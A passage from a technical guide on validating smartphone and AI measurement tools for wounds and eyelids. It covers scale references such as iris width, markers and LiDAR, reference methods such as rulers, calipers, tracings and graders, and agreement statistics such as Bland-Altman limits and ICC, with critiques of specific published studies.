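| Patients with congenital glaucoma | 13.50 mm | 13% short |

Average widths in most of the groups past infancy differ less than the widths of individuals within a group. Among the Chinese patients with myopia, 95% of widths lay between 10.91 and 12.39 mm, and the full range was 10.2 to 13.3 mm. Using a separate constant for each population would remove some bias but leave most of the error for an individual patient.

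Pirayesh, Hassanzadeh-Samani and colleagues (2023), in *A deep learning framework to scale linear facial measurements to actual size*, compared caliper measurements of 94 people's faces with the same distances calculated from photographs, using an assumed iris width as the scale. The outer corners of the eyes were 98 mm apart on average, and 95% of the differences between the two methods were expected to fall within about ±6.5 mm. That is just under 7% of the distance, roughly the error expected from natural variation in iris width. They tried iris widths from 10.5 to 13.5 mm and chose 12.2 mm because it fitted these people best, so the average error would probably be larger in a new group.

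Many validations can't detect this error. *VisionMetric Suite for periocular measurement in ophthalmic plastic surgery* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the program's measurements with surgeons' measurements on the same photographs and found excellent reliability for MRD1 (ICC 0.96). This is useful evidence that the program finds the eyelid, but the surgeons also converted pixels to millimetres by assuming an 11.77 mm iris. If every patient's iris had been 13 mm wide, both sets of measurements would have been more than 9% too small and would have matched just as well. The developers acknowledge an error of roughly ±5% from iris variation and say that nobody has independently validated the absolute measurements.

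The error does not affect a percentage change in MRD1, because an adult's iris stays much the same size between visits, and it only slightly affects a comparison of the left and right lids. The length of the eye opening is a poorer scale than the iris. Healy and Stephan found that it varies about twice as much between people as corneal width does, relative to its size. A drooping lid can also hide the outer corner of the eye.

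### What a depth sensor adds

Some phones and tablets, including the iPhone 12 Pro and iPad Pro, have a LiDAR sensor, which measures distance by timing how long light takes to bounce back. The software outlines the wound in the ordinary picture and looks up the distance at each pixel inside the outline. It then reverses the pinhole relation to find each point's sideways position in millimetres, multiplying the point's pixel offset from the centre of the image by its distance and dividing by the focal length. It joins neighbouring points into small triangles and adds up their areas. This method needs no marker and includes the area that a flat photograph misses when the wound is curved.

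The scale now depends on the sensor's distance reading. If the sensor reads 255 mm when the wound is 250 mm away, lengths come out 2% too long and the area 4% too large.

*Comparison of 3D and 2D area measurement of acute burn wounds* tested an app that measures area in both 3D and 2D, using a round wax "burn" of 43 cm² placed at eleven sites on 21 volunteers. The average 3D area at each site was between 98% and 108% of the true value. The 2D and 3D areas were practically equal on the lower back, but the 3D area was about 22% larger on the thumb side of the forearm. For one volunteer, the app measured 43.6 cm² in 3D at that site and only 34.6 cm² in 2D.

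The back of the hand did not fit the pattern. The researchers calculated that it was nearly as flat as the abdomen, yet its 3D area was 34% to 40% larger than its 2D area. The wax disc was about 7.4 cm across, so it may have hung over the edges of the hand. A single curvature value for a body part can't predict how much a photograph will underestimate the area.

The gap between 3D and flat areas was even wider for patients' burns. For burns on the foot, the 3D area rose 1.9 times as fast as the flat area, compared with ratios of 1.1 to 1.2 for the wax disc on volunteers' feet. Large burns wrap farther around the body, which could explain the wider gap, but noisy depth readings also roughen the computed surface and tend to add area. There was no independent measurement of these burns, so the patient data cannot separate the two explanations.

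Software can also build a 3D surface without a depth sensor, by combining ordinary phone pictures taken from different angles. *AI-Driven Three-Dimensional Reconstruction and Quantitative Analysis for Burn Injury Assessment* (2026) cites several studies in which this improved area measurements on curved skin. The pictures alone give the surface's shape but not its size, so the method still needs a scale. The video technique in *Measuring Surface Area of Skin Lesions with 2D and 3D Algorithms* gets the scale from an object of known size in the scene.

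Wound depth is harder to measure than area because the software must estimate where the skin would have been without the wound. In *Accurate AI-Based Characterization of Wound Size and Tissue Composition*, Lindborg, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), one of whom works for the app's maker, tested SeeWound 2, which uses a LiDAR sensor to measure depth from an imaginary skin surface across the wound's edge. The average error on 51 model wounds was 1.13 mm, but the app measured a 35 mm deep wound as 27 mm. Its resolution was only ±3 mm, so it couldn't tell the shallowest wounds apart. The app might show that a deep pressure ulcer is filling in, but it would be little use for a leg ulcer 2 mm deep.

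Better hardware or processing may close that gap. In *Non-Invasive 3D Wound Measurement with RGB-D Imaging*, Harkämper, Lebrat and colleagues (2026) combined colour and depth images to reconstruct silicone wounds to within a millimetre. Silicone wounds don't bleed or move, so the method next needs to be tested on patients. Linden and colleagues describe a suitable study design for testing their dedicated imager. A calibrated 3D scanner provided the true depths of 17 models and 34 real wounds, and the imager's users did not know these depths.

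Volume measurements have the weakest support because part of the boundary is often hidden. Mazurek, Domagała and Matkowski (2026), in *Smartphone-Based 3D Surface Imaging for Breast Anthropometry, Symmetry Assessment, and Volumetry*, found nine publications on smartphone breast scanning, only two of which had measuring volume as a main aim. Distances between visible points agreed well with tape measurements. Volumes were lower than those from MRI, partly because a surface scan cannot show where the breast ends at the back. Legs are easier to measure because a scan can go all the way round them. *Evaluation of Smartphones Equipped with Light Detection and Ranging Technology* found phone LiDAR reliable for the ankle, calf and knee in patients with leg swelling, but not yet good enough for the foot and thigh.

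### Matching the scale to the claim

For the foot ulcer claim, a printed marker is still the sensible default. It costs almost nothing, works with any phone and appears in the picture, so a reviewer can later see if the card was crooked. Its errors come mainly from placement, which training can improve. On a curved foot, two flexible rulers are worth the extra effort. A depth sensor is more useful for large burns or wounds that wrap round a limb, and a flat photograph cannot replace it where the claim includes depth. A clinic that relies on the sensor must restrict the claim to devices that have one.

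The iris is usually a good enough scale reference for an adult's MRD1. A sticker of known size is safer for distances across the face, for infants and for eyes with an abnormal cornea. Rana and colleagues put a 24 mm dot on the forehead and photographed people from a metre away. At that distance, a forehead 10 mm nearer the camera than the eyes causes an error of 1%, but at 300 mm the error would be about 3%.

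The tester can check a marker or depth sensor before involving any patients. The tester prints a disc of known area and photographs it, first flat on a board and then wrapped round a tube as thick as a shin. The tester then repeats the test with the board tilted to 15° and 30° and, for a marker, with the card raised by 10 and 20 mm. The readings should follow the geometry above. If they are wrong even on the flat board with the card level, the fault lies in the software or the printing. A card printed at 97% of its intended size makes every area 6% too large.

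## Choosing a reference measurement: rulers, calipers, tracings and human graders

The printed disc is an easy test because the tester knows its area. A patient's ulcer has to be measured by a person, who also makes errors. If a nurse's ruler measurement gives an area 30% too large, a perfect app will appear to read 23% too low, and a developer who adjusts the app to match the ruler will make it inaccurate.

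A reference must be more accurate than the tool and must not share its errors. Few references meet both requirements on a real patient, so most studies need more than one.

| Reference | What a close match supports | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Object of known size, such as a printed wound shape | The scale and the arithmetic | Finding the edge of a real wound |
| Caliper or ruler on the patient | A length in real millimetres | The area of an irregular shape |
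| Tracing on film laid over the wound | The area, even on gently curved skin | Whether another clinician would put the edge there |
| Ruler length times width | Rough consistency with a clinic's old records | The true area |
| Outline drawn on the tool's own photograph | Finding the edge where a clinician sees it | The scale, the camera angle and the curve of the skin |

### From printed shapes to real wounds

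A printed reference needs very little human judgement. *Wound Area Measurement with Digital Planimetry* measured 40 printed wound shapes by scanning them at a fixed resolution and counting the dark pixels, each of which covers a known area. When the same shapes were traced by hand on photographs, the median error was 1.73% with one ruler in the picture and 0.43% with two.

Errors can be that small because a printed shape has an unmistakable edge. Linden and colleagues tested their handheld imager on printed shapes stuck to flat, curved and slanted surfaces, and then on patients. In automatic mode, the average error was 2.6% for the shapes and 6.6% for real wounds. The wounds were harder to measure, but the reference was also less certain because it came from three clinicians' tracings. We can't tell from these two averages how much each factor contributed to the increase.

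The printed test should come first, since a tool that mismeasures a printed shape is unlikely to do better with a wound on a heel. It also reveals simple faults such as coarse rounding. The Visitrak, a tablet that calculates area from a traced outline, displays only one decimal place, so it can show a true area of 0.149 cm² as 0.1 or 0.2 cm², an error of about a third either way.

### Why length times width is too large

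A nurse using a paper ruler measures the wound's greatest length, then its greatest width at right angles to that, and multiplies the two. This gives the area of a rectangle that just contains the wound. An ellipse of length L and width W has an area of π/4 × L × W, or 0.785 × L × W, so the ruler method overstates the area of an elliptical wound by 27%, whether the wound is circular or long and thin. For example, an oval ulcer measuring 4 cm by 3 cm covers 9.4 cm², but the nurse would record 12 cm².

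Multiplying a wound's length by its width overstates the area of an ellipse by 27%, which multiplying the result by 0.785 corrects. Arundel, Fairhurst and colleagues (2018), in *Pilot feasibility randomized clinical trial of negative‐pressure wound therapy versus usual care*, recorded ruler areas with and without this correction, and also traced the wounds where they could. But the correction only suits wounds that are roughly elliptical. *Comparison of Wound Surface Area Measurements* (2023) cites a test on plaster wound models in which the ruler method overstated the area of a circle by 39%, an L-shape by 36% and a pear shape by 74%. The formula alone would overstate the circle's area by only 27%, so the testers must also have measured its diameter 4% to 5% too long.

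The paper's data, from 177 wounds at an Arizona clinic, show that the problem comes from multiplying length by width. Lengths and widths did not differ significantly between the ruler and an AI-based phone app, but average areas did. The average was 20.20 cm² by ruler and 12.81 cm² by app, which makes the ruler figure 58% larger. The paper reports the same gap as 36.6% of the ruler area. The clinic bills for removing dead tissue partly by area, and the ruler areas would have supported 321 billing codes, compared with 239 for the app areas. One physician took both readings, ruler first, and the study had no independent measure of the true area.

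The percentage by which a ruler overstates a wound's area depends on the wound's shape, so the error doesn't cancel out of the healing rate if the shape changes. Suppose an oval ulcer loses 53% of its area and becomes pear-shaped. If the overstatement rises from 27% to 74%, as on the plaster models, the ruler measurements show a fall of only 36%.

People also disagree about where to put the ruler. In *A Prospective Trial of Interrater and Intrarater Reliability of Wound Measurement* (2017), 25 volunteers, from medical students to senior doctors, measured 12 wound photographs with a ruler and with an app that outlines the wound itself, then repeated the measurements a week later. Ruler areas were 30% larger, close to the difference expected for an ellipse. The ICC between raters was 0.77 for the app and 0.34 for the ruler.

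When the same person measured twice, the ICCs were 0.99 and 0.92. So each volunteer was fairly consistent with the ruler, but volunteers differed from one another in how they used it. For a clinic where different nurses measure the same ulcer, that difference is a bigger concern than the 27%.

The trial is weaker evidence that the app is accurate. All 25 people used the same software on the same pictures, so some of their agreement comes from the software. Nobody knew the true areas of the wounds, so an app that added a centimetre all round every wound could have shown just as much agreement.

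### Calipers, and a ruler in front of the eye

A caliper measures the gap between two points without a camera or a pixel scale, so it is a convincing reference for distances across the face, as long as the examiner doesn't squeeze the skin. It is not useful for measuring a lid edge in front of the cornea. To measure MRD1, clinicians usually shine a pen torch at the eye and hold a millimetre ruler in front of it. *Artificial intelligence-driven virtual reality eye-tracking* lists several sources of error in this method, including a raised brow and parallax, the shift in a reading when the examiner looks at the ruler from an angle.

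Rounding to whole millimetres also adds an error with a standard deviation of 0.29 mm, and the eyelid claim allowed 0.3 mm for all sources of error combined. Chen and colleagues had doctors measure enlarged photographs in steps of 0.25 mm, which reduces that standard deviation to 0.07 mm.

Andrade, Matos and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability between measurements obtained by caliper and digital photography in facial anthropometry*, compared a digital caliper with smartphone photographs of 60 people's faces. They marked the landmarks on the skin in pencil and photographed each person from 1.5 m with the phone on a tripod. Two trained examiners then measured the photographs by hand in two programs, without AI. The examiners agreed almost perfectly, with ICCs above 0.97 for every distance.

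Even so, distances measured from the photographs were far shorter than those measured by caliper. Women's noses averaged 33.5 mm wide by caliper and 23.3 mm in one of the programs. The distance from the outer corner of the right eye to the corner of the mouth averaged 72.9 mm in men by caliper and 41.0 mm by photograph. The shortfall ranged from about 30% to 44% across the face.

The main cause was almost certainly the scale. The researchers put each photograph into PowerPoint, resized it and drew a 10 mm line on the slide. That line had no fixed relation to 10 mm on the face, and the scene contained nothing of known size. Andrade and colleagues acknowledge that their method did not correct for pixel size. A wrong scale alone would shorten every distance in a picture by the same percentage, so something else, perhaps depth, also contributed. A caliper measures the sloping distance from the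 eye to the mouth, which appears shorter in a photograph taken from the front.

The study therefore provides little evidence about how well a phone could measure with a marker in the picture. It is more useful as a warning about graders, because two careful people agreed with each other while both were wrong by a third or more, and only comparison with the caliper revealed the error.

The caliper readings had their own uncertainty. The researchers tested the examiners' consistency only on photographs, because repeating the caliper sessions was difficult. Half of the 60 people had left and right sides that differed by at least 2 mm when measured by caliper, but only six or seven did when measured on photographs. Shrunken photographic distances would hide some real asymmetry, and unsteady caliper readings would add some false asymmetry. The size of each effect can't be determined without repeated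 caliper readings.

### Tracing on film and tracing on a screen

For area, the nearest equivalent to a caliper is a transparent film. The clinician lays it over the wound and traces the edge with a marker, then counts the grid squares inside the line or retraces it on a tablet. Some clinicians have cut out the outline and weighed it. *Automated Image-Based Wound Area Assessment in Outpatient Clinics Using Computer-Aided Methods* describes film as traditionally the most reliable method without electronic devices. Film also bends with the skin, so on a curved surface such as a shin it captures area that a flat photograph misses.

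Tracing film touches the wound, which can hurt, introduce contamination and distort the edge. The clinician still has to decide where the edge is, and *A Comparison of Wound Area Measurement Techniques* notes that tracing becomes less reliable as wounds get smaller.

Drawing the outline on the tool's own photograph is painless for the patient and cheap. It fairly tests whether the software finds the wound's edge, but the clinician's outline and the software's are both subject to the same shadows and tilt. If both also take their scale from the same badly placed card, both areas will be wrong by the same percentage. Linden and colleagues avoided some of these shared errors by tracing the reference on a separate photograph, taken with another camera and with two calibration stickers beside the wound.

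For the foot ulcer claim, a sensible plan is to start with printed shapes and then trace each patient's ulcer on film at the same visit. The person tracing should not have seen the app's reading. Also outlining the ulcer on the photographs helps to find the cause of an error. If the app matches the photographic outline but not the film, the error probably comes from the scale or the curve of the foot rather than from the network.

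### Agreement from a shared assumption

Wang and colleagues could not have detected a wrong scale in VisionMetric Suite, because the surgeons who checked the program assumed the same iris width of 11.77 mm. Suppose a patient's iris is really 13 mm wide. The program finds the lid 64 pixels above the centre of the eye, and a surgeon finds it 66 pixels above. The assumed width gives a scale of 0.05 mm per pixel, so their readings are 3.2 and 3.3 mm. But each pixel really covers about 0.055 mm, which puts the lid at roughly 3.6 mm. Both readings are 0.3 to 0.4 mm too low, yet they differ by only 0.1 mm.

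The comparison detects only the two-pixel disagreement about the lid's position. Wang and colleagues argue that the comparison is still valid because both methods used the same iris width. That is true for locating the eyelid, but a surgeon who reads "3.2 mm" on a screen also relies on the conversion from pixels to millimetres.

The choice of photographs also favoured the program. It failed to place all its landmarks on 12 of 226 photographs, and the researchers drew their 30 test images at random from the other 214. The ICC of 0.96 for MRD1 therefore comes only from photographs that the program could read. All the photographs were taken with a Canon digital camera from one metre away, under standardised lighting, so a clinic that uses phones would need to test the program again.

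One patient's results suggest that something was wrong with the absolute values. She was 18, and her left eyelid had drooped since birth, yet the program gave that lid an MRD1 of 5.18 mm. That is above two published normal ranges, 4 to 5 mm and 2.5 to 5.0 mm. *Risk of ptosis following eyelid speculum assisted intravitreal anti-VEGF injections* counts a lid as drooping only at 2.00 mm or less. The program measured 6.52 mm for her other eye. On a cornea of average height, a lid that high would sit more than a millimetre above the cornea's top edge and leave a strip of white showing.

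Natural variation in iris width can't explain this, because her iris would have to be 4.5 mm wide for the drooping lid to be at 2 mm. The program may have misjudged the edges of the iris or misplaced a landmark. The relative result made sense, since the left lid was lower than the right and rose after surgery. Wang and colleagues offer the case only as an illustration of the program's output, but it is still a reminder to check whether the millimetre values are plausible for the patient before relying on the ICC.

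Chen and colleagues chose a more independent reference. They put a 20 mm scale on the bridge of the nose, and the doctors used it to measure the eyelid, but the program did not. If the program had made a large error in converting pixels to millimetres, its measurements would have differed from the doctors'. However, the nose is nearer the camera than the eyelid, which would make the doctors' readings too low. If the gap were 10 mm and the phone 250 mm away, the error would be 4%, or 0.16 mm for a lid at 4 mm.

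That bias is small, but the comparison could not have revealed it, because the network was trained on measurements that doctors made in this way and would have learned the same bias. A program trained on one team's measurements needs testing against another team's measurements, made by a different method.

### Thirteen wounds left out

In the *WoundAmbit* study, the graders disagreed too much to provide a clear reference. Borst and colleagues asked three dermatologists to estimate the length and width of 20 wounds from photographs, and planned to use the average as the reference. For one wound, the doctors gave lengths of 10, 45 and 8 mm. They dropped an image if the gap between the highest and lowest estimates of either length or width was more than half the median estimate. This removed 13 images, so the published accuracy figures come from the remaining seven. Average errors on those images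 were up to 4.4 mm in length and 3.2 mm in width, depending on the network.

There is a case for these exclusions. When two experts say a wound is 30 mm long and the third says 5 mm, the average of 22 mm matches none of their estimates, and an error measured against it means little. Borst and colleagues also published every estimate for all 20 images, so readers can check how the exclusions affected the results.

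The combined networks had an average length error of about 10 mm over all 20 images, compared with 4 mm on the seven images. Using the median of the doctors' estimates instead of the average still gives an error of about 10 mm, so stray estimates from single doctors are not the main reason for the difference.

Some of the dropped images look like failures of the software. The three doctors measured one wound as 90, 90 and 40 mm long, while the five networks' estimates were between 20 and 32 mm. Every doctor's measurement was longer than any network's estimate, but the image dropped out of the calculation because the doctors disagreed with each other.

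Experts tend to disagree about wounds with faint or ragged edges, which are also hard for software to measure, so removing the disputed wounds tends to leave the ones on which the tool does well. The seven images support a claim only about wounds whose size dermatologists can agree on from a photograph. A clinic could hardly limit the tool to those wounds, since three dermatologists would have to look at each picture first.

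A better remedy is to improve the reference measurement. In *AI‐Based Wound Measurement in a Telemedicine‐Style Workflow*, Dege, Borst and colleagues (2026) had two experienced raters measure wounds at the bedside with a ruler. They tested two of the same networks on 20 photographs, after preset rules had excluded another 20. Average length errors were 8.2 and 6.8 mm, compared with 4.4 and 4.0 mm for the same networks on the seven *WoundAmbit* images. The comparison is rough because the mix of wounds may have differed, but the larger errors are probably a better guide to those a clinic would see.

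Both networks also underestimated wound width compared with the ruler, by 4.2 and 6.4 mm on average. Dege and colleagues attribute this partly to a cautious setting that leaves uncertain pixels at the wound's edge out of the mask. Multiplying ruler length by width would have given a poor reference for area, but this comparison needed only length and width, which a ruler measures well.

### Getting more out of several graders

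Graders are useful only if they work independently, without seeing the tool's reading, one another's readings or anything that hints at the expected answer. In the study of eyelids after eye injections, two investigators measured the photographs without knowing which eye had received the injections, and a third handled the data.

Training should include a written rule for locating the edge and a set of practice photographs, with time to discuss disagreements before the study starts. Andrade and colleagues gave their examiners a 14-hour course that ended in a test. Training reduces the differences between examiners but does not remove them. In *Development of a Method for Clinical Evaluation* (Howell, Liu and colleagues, 2021), physicians followed a tracing protocol and a written definition of the wound as the largest open area plus any smaller ones within 2 cm of it. On one photograph, two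 physicians still outlined completely separate patches of skin.

Averaging several graders' estimates removes only some of their error. In the study by Dege and colleagues, five physicians estimated wound sizes from the photographs by eye. Their individual estimates were off by an average of 10.1 mm in length and 9.0 mm in width. Averaging the five estimates for each wound reduced these errors to 8.2 and 6.5 mm. If the physicians' errors had been independent, averaging would have cut them by more than half, but the physicians tended to err in the same direction. Their length estimates were 3.4 mm too short on average, and averaging did not reduce that bias.

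Linden and colleagues combined tracings with STAPLE, an algorithm that estimates how well each person traces and gives the better tracers more weight. This can reduce the effect of a careless tracer's errors. But STAPLE makes these estimates without an independent reference, so two people who consistently make the same mistake may outweigh a third who is right.

A study also needs a rule for large disagreements between graders. Wang and colleagues brought in a third surgeon when the first two differed substantially, but did not give the threshold. The protocol should set one, such as a 15% difference in area, and the third grader should take a new measurement without seeing the tool's result. The team should keep the original readings. The bedside raters in the study by Dege and colleagues settled their differences by discussion and recorded only the agreed value, so nobody can calculate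 how uncertain that reference was.

### Comparing the tool with the graders' own disagreement

When no reference is clearly right, the tester can check whether the tool differs from the graders more than the graders differ from one another. Howell and colleagues did this with 199 wound photographs from two centres. Two physicians at each centre traced the wounds independently, and so did an AI tool from Droice Labs, which employed some of the authors. The tool started from a rough region already drawn around each wound, which gave it some help.

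The tool differed from a physician about as much as two physicians differed from each other, with median differences in area of 11.5% and 11.2% respectively. However, the tool missed slightly more of the wound than a second physician did (a median of 7.7% against 5.7%), a statistically significant difference.

Howell and colleagues then showed the tracings to other wound specialists without saying who or what had made them. The specialists judged that 60% of the tool's tracings and 68% of the physicians' tracings met the written definition, so the tool came close to the physicians, who had set a rather low standard. One specialist correctly picked out the tool's tracing in only 3 of 89 photographs.

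The *WoundAmbit* estimates allow the same comparison on all 20 images, including the 13 that Borst and colleagues excluded. On average, the combined networks' length differed from a dermatologist's by 13 mm, while two dermatologists differed from each other by 17 mm. This result is more favourable to the software than the 10 mm error suggests. However, it is only an average, and it includes the wound that every network measured as far too small.

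A perfect tool would differ from a grader only by the grader's error, whereas the difference between two graders contains errors from both. If those errors are independent and similar in size, a perfect tool would differ from a grader about 71% as much as two graders differ from each other, or 12 mm for the dermatologists. A tool that differs from a grader as much as a second grader does is about as error-prone as a grader.

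The comparison also becomes easier to pass as the graders get worse, so the tester should first compare the graders' own error with the limit in the claim. If differences between tracings follow a bell curve, the 11.2% median between physicians implies an error of about 12% for a single tracing, while the ulcer claim allows 7%. The true error is probably higher than 12%, because a quarter of the differences were above 35%. Even if errors were independent, averaging three such graders would only reduce the reference error to about 7%, and halving that would take twelve.

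Few clinics can find twelve graders. Better photographs and a stricter rule for marking edges may help more than adding graders, since the photographs in the study by Howell and colleagues were taken during routine care, with various devices and no standard method.

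## Calculating agreement and reliability

Suppose a clinic has tried an eyelid program on 30 patients, one eye each. It has 30 pairs of readings, the program's MRD1 and a surgeon's MRD1 for the same lid, and wants to know how far apart the two are likely to be for the next patient. Two statisticians, Bland and Altman (1986), in *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, set out what has become the standard calculation. *Statistical Methods Used to Test for Agreement of Medical Instruments*, a later review, found it in 85% of agreement studies. A spreadsheet is enough:

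1. For each patient, subtract the surgeon's reading from the program's.
2. Average these differences. The result is the bias.
3. Calculate the standard deviation (SD) of the differences, which measures how widely they scatter around the bias.
4. Limits of agreement = bias ± 1.96 × SD.

The 1.96 comes from the bell curve, in which 95% of values lie within 1.96 SDs of the average. Bland and Altman also plot each difference against the average of the two readings. The limits make sense only if the points form a level band of even width.

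If the bias is 0.1 mm and the SD is 0.6 mm, the limits are 0.1 ± 1.18 mm, or −1.08 to 1.28 mm. For about 19 patients in 20, the program's measurement will be between 1.08 mm lower and 1.28 mm higher than the surgeon's.

The bias alone would make agreement look much better. *Deep learning-based image analysis for automated measurement of eyelid morphology* took biases of 0.09 to 0.15 mm as a sign of excellent agreement, and the example program's bias falls within that range.

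Thirty patients don't pin the limits down very well. A standard error is the typical amount by which an estimate would vary from one sample of patients to another, and Bland and Altman give two:

standard error of the bias = SD ÷ √n

standard error of each limit ≈ SD × √(3 ÷ n)

Multiplying each standard error by about 2 (2.05 for 30 patients) gives the margin of a 95% confidence interval. Here the bias is uncertain by ±0.22 mm and each limit by about ±0.4 mm, so the upper limit could plausibly be from 0.9 to 1.7 mm. These symmetrical intervals are approximate. Shieh (2018), in *The appropriateness of Bland-Altman's approximate confidence intervals for limits of agreement*, criticises them and describes exact ones, which are worth using in a small study. Many researchers report no interval. Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2016), in *Sample Size for Assessing Agreement between Two Methods of Measurement*,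 cite a survey in which only 6% of 50 laboratory studies reported one.

### Points inside the limits

Cakmakci and Yildiz Telatar (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy of smartphone and macro camera imaging for dental caries*, used these plots to compare photographs with dental examinations. The study didn't involve AI; two dentists counted decayed and filled teeth in 200 adults, and two others counted them from photographs. The average count was 6.30 from the iPhone photographs and 8.75 in the clinic. According to the limits of agreement, a count from photographs could be anywhere from 8 teeth too low to 3 too high.

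Cakmakci and Yildiz Telatar nevertheless judged the agreement acceptable, because most of the points on their plots lay within the limits. But the calculation places the limits so that they hold about 95% of the points. If every error had been ten times as large, the limits would have been ten times as wide, and about 95% of the points would still have been inside. The plot can show acceptable agreement only if the limits themselves lie within a range that clinicians chose beforehand, and this study had no such range. (Part of the gap was unavoidable, since the clinic dentists also had X-rays, which show decay that a photograph can't.)

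The results table also calculates the iPhone's bias and its limits of agreement in opposite directions. The bias of −2.45 teeth is photograph minus clinic, while the limits of −3.09 to 7.99 are clinic minus photograph. The mismatch is detectable because the bias always lies halfway between the limits, and the midpoint of these limits is +2.45. Anyone who read the figures together would conclude that photographs can overcount by about eight teeth, when the limits show that they can undercount by that many.

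The same check reveals a misprint in the abstract by Chen and colleagues. They also measured levator function, the distance the upper lid travels between looking down and looking up. The abstract gives limits of agreement of −0.63 to 2.53 mm, which have a midpoint of 0.95 mm, but the bias was −0.05 mm. The main text gives the lower limit as −2.63 mm, which makes the midpoint equal the bias.

### The error in one reading

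To follow a patient over time, the clinic needs to know how much the program's readings vary when the lid hasn't changed. It photographs each lid twice, a few minutes apart, and subtracts one reading from the other. The SD of these differences is the square root of the average squared difference. Suppose it is 0.4 mm.

standard error of measurement = SD of repeat differences ÷ √2 = 0.28 mm

repeatability coefficient = 1.96 × SD of repeat differences = 0.78 mm

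minimal detectable change = 1.96 × √2 × standard error of measurement = 0.78 mm

The standard error of measurement is the typical error in a single reading. The formula divides by √2 because each difference contains the errors of two readings. Two readings of an unchanged lid will differ by more than the repeatability coefficient only one time in twenty. Measurement error alone could explain a change in readings from 3.0 to 2.4 mm.

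The minimal detectable change applies the same arithmetic to follow-up readings. If different nurses will take the two readings in practice, different nurses must also take the repeat readings in the study. Some researchers use 90% confidence instead of 95%, which replaces 1.96 with 1.645 and lowers the threshold here to 0.66 mm, so readers need to check the confidence level before comparing two apps.

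Repeat readings don't reveal errors that recur every time for the same patient, such as the error caused by an iris wider than the program assumes. If the program and the surgeon contributed equally to the 0.6 mm SD of the differences between their measurements, each would have an error SD of 0.42 mm, but the program's repeat readings show an SD of only 0.28 mm. The remainder is recurring error.

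### Why the ICC depends on the patients

ICC = variance between patients ÷ total variance

Variance is the square of the SD, so if the two methods in the example share the error variance equally, each has an error variance of 0.6² ÷ 2 = 0.18.

If the true MRD1 values have an SD of 2.0 mm, as they might in a group that includes both patients with severe ptosis and healthy volunteers, the ICC is 4.00 ÷ (4.00 + 0.18) = 0.96. If the SD is 0.8 mm, as it might be among a clinic's borderline referrals, the ICC is 0.64 ÷ (0.64 + 0.18) = 0.78. On a common scale, the first ICC is "excellent" and the second is "good", even though the errors are identical and the limits of agreement are −1.08 to 1.28 mm in both groups.

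The ICC also has several kinds, and *Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019) compares three that apply to single readings. In the table, P is the variance between patients, B is the variance due to bias (half the squared bias when there are two methods) and E is the remaining error variance. The last two columns use the group with an SD of 0.8 mm.

| Form | What it estimates | ICC with a bias of 0.1 mm | ICC with a bias of 1.0 mm |
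|---|---|---|---|
| One-way, ICC(1) | P ÷ (P + E), but only if there is no bias | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| Absolute agreement, ICC(A,1) | P ÷ (P + B + E) | 0.78 | 0.48 |
| Consistency, ICC(C,1) | P ÷ (P + E) | 0.78 | 0.78 |

The consistency form of the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is unaffected by a bias of even a whole millimetre. It suits a study that only needs to rank patients, but a tool that must measure millimetres accurately needs the absolute agreement form. Liljequist and colleagues recommend calculating the one-way, consistency and absolute agreement forms. Nearly equal values mean there is little bias, but if consistency is clearly higher than absolute agreement, there is bias and the one-way value is meaningless. A reader should also check whether an ICC refers to single readings or to averages, because averaging two readings would raise an ICC of 0.78 to 0.88.

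For two methods, a spreadsheet can calculate the absolute agreement ICC almost exactly from four numbers:

ICC ≈ (V₁ + V₂ − V_D) ÷ (V₁ + V₂ + bias²)

V₁ and V₂ are the variances of each method's readings, and V_D is the variance of the differences. In the example, the formula gives (0.82 + 0.82 − 0.36) ÷ (0.82 + 0.82 + 0.01) = 0.78. A reader can also rearrange the formula to estimate limits of agreement that a paper left out.

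The ordinary correlation coefficient, r, is a worse guide than the ICC because it measures how closely the points follow any sloping straight line, not just the line where the two measurements are equal. A program that reported every lid at half its true height would still have a correlation of 1. Bland and Altman compared two meters that measure how fast a person can breathe out. The correlation was 0.94, but one meter could read 80 litres a minute below the other or 76 above it, which they considered unacceptable. A tiny p-value for r isn't evidence of agreement either, since it only shows that the two methods are related, as expected when both measure the same thing.

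### Errors that change with size

A bias of 0.1 mm can be an average of very different errors. Suppose the program reads 0.5 mm too high when MRD1 is 1 mm, 0.1 mm too high at 3 mm and 0.3 mm too low at 5 mm. This proportional bias makes ptosis look milder in the patients who have it most severely. Chen and colleagues cite a similar fault in an earlier device, the Volk Eye Check, which tends to overestimate MRD1 in patients with ptosis.

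Proportional bias appears on the plot as a slope. The tester fits a line, difference = a + b × average, and draws sloping limits above and below it at 1.96 SDs of the scatter around the line. For this program, a is 0.7 mm and b is −0.2. A slope can also appear because one method has more random error than the other, so the low and high readings need a closer look before anyone recalibrates the tool.

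Connor, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of a Smartphone-Based Method for Measuring Anterior Chamber Depth*, found proportional bias in another eye measurement, the depth of the fluid-filled space between the cornea and the lens. People with a shallow anterior chamber are at risk of a sudden form of glaucoma. The researchers photographed 43 people's eyes from the side with an iPhone, measured two distances on each picture and converted their ratio into a depth with a published formula. The reference was optical coherence tomography (OCT), a scan that shows the eye in cross-section.

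The phone underestimated chamber depth by 0.28 mm on average, with limits of agreement of roughly −0.67 to 0.12 mm, and the error was greater in deeper chambers. Connor and colleagues reasonably point out that this may matter less for screening, which looks for shallow chambers. However, the participants were healthy 19- to 27-year-olds with an average depth of 3.05 mm, and the researchers acknowledge that the study contains little evidence about chambers under 2 mm.

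Their coefficient for the phone's proportional bias, 0.532, appears to be a correlation, because that fits the p-values they report for 43 people. A correlation shows that a slope exists but not how steep it is, though the figure is easy to misread as half a millimetre of error per millimetre of depth. The phone's SD, printed as 0.32 mm, is probably a misprint. The differences between the two methods can only slope if their readings have different spreads, and the printed SDs (0.29 mm for OCT) would produce a slight slope in the opposite direction to the one reported. The other results imply an SD of about 0.19 mm for the phone.

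A narrow spread like that would make sense, because a formula fitted to data tends to pull extreme values towards the average. A neural network trained to minimise squared error, like the one Chen and colleagues used, can do the same, overestimating the lowest lids and underestimating the highest.

With wounds, the scatter usually grows with the area, so limits in square centimetres are too wide for small ulcers and too narrow for large ones. Bland and Altman's remedy is to take the logarithm of every reading, calculate the limits as usual and convert them back, which gives limits as ratios. If each reading has the 7% error that the ulcer claim allows, the log differences between two readings have an SD of about 0.099, and the limits convert back to 0.82 and 1.21. The second reading of an unchanged ulcer will therefore usually be between 82% and 121% of the first, and a measured fall has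 to exceed 18% to be distinguishable from measurement error.

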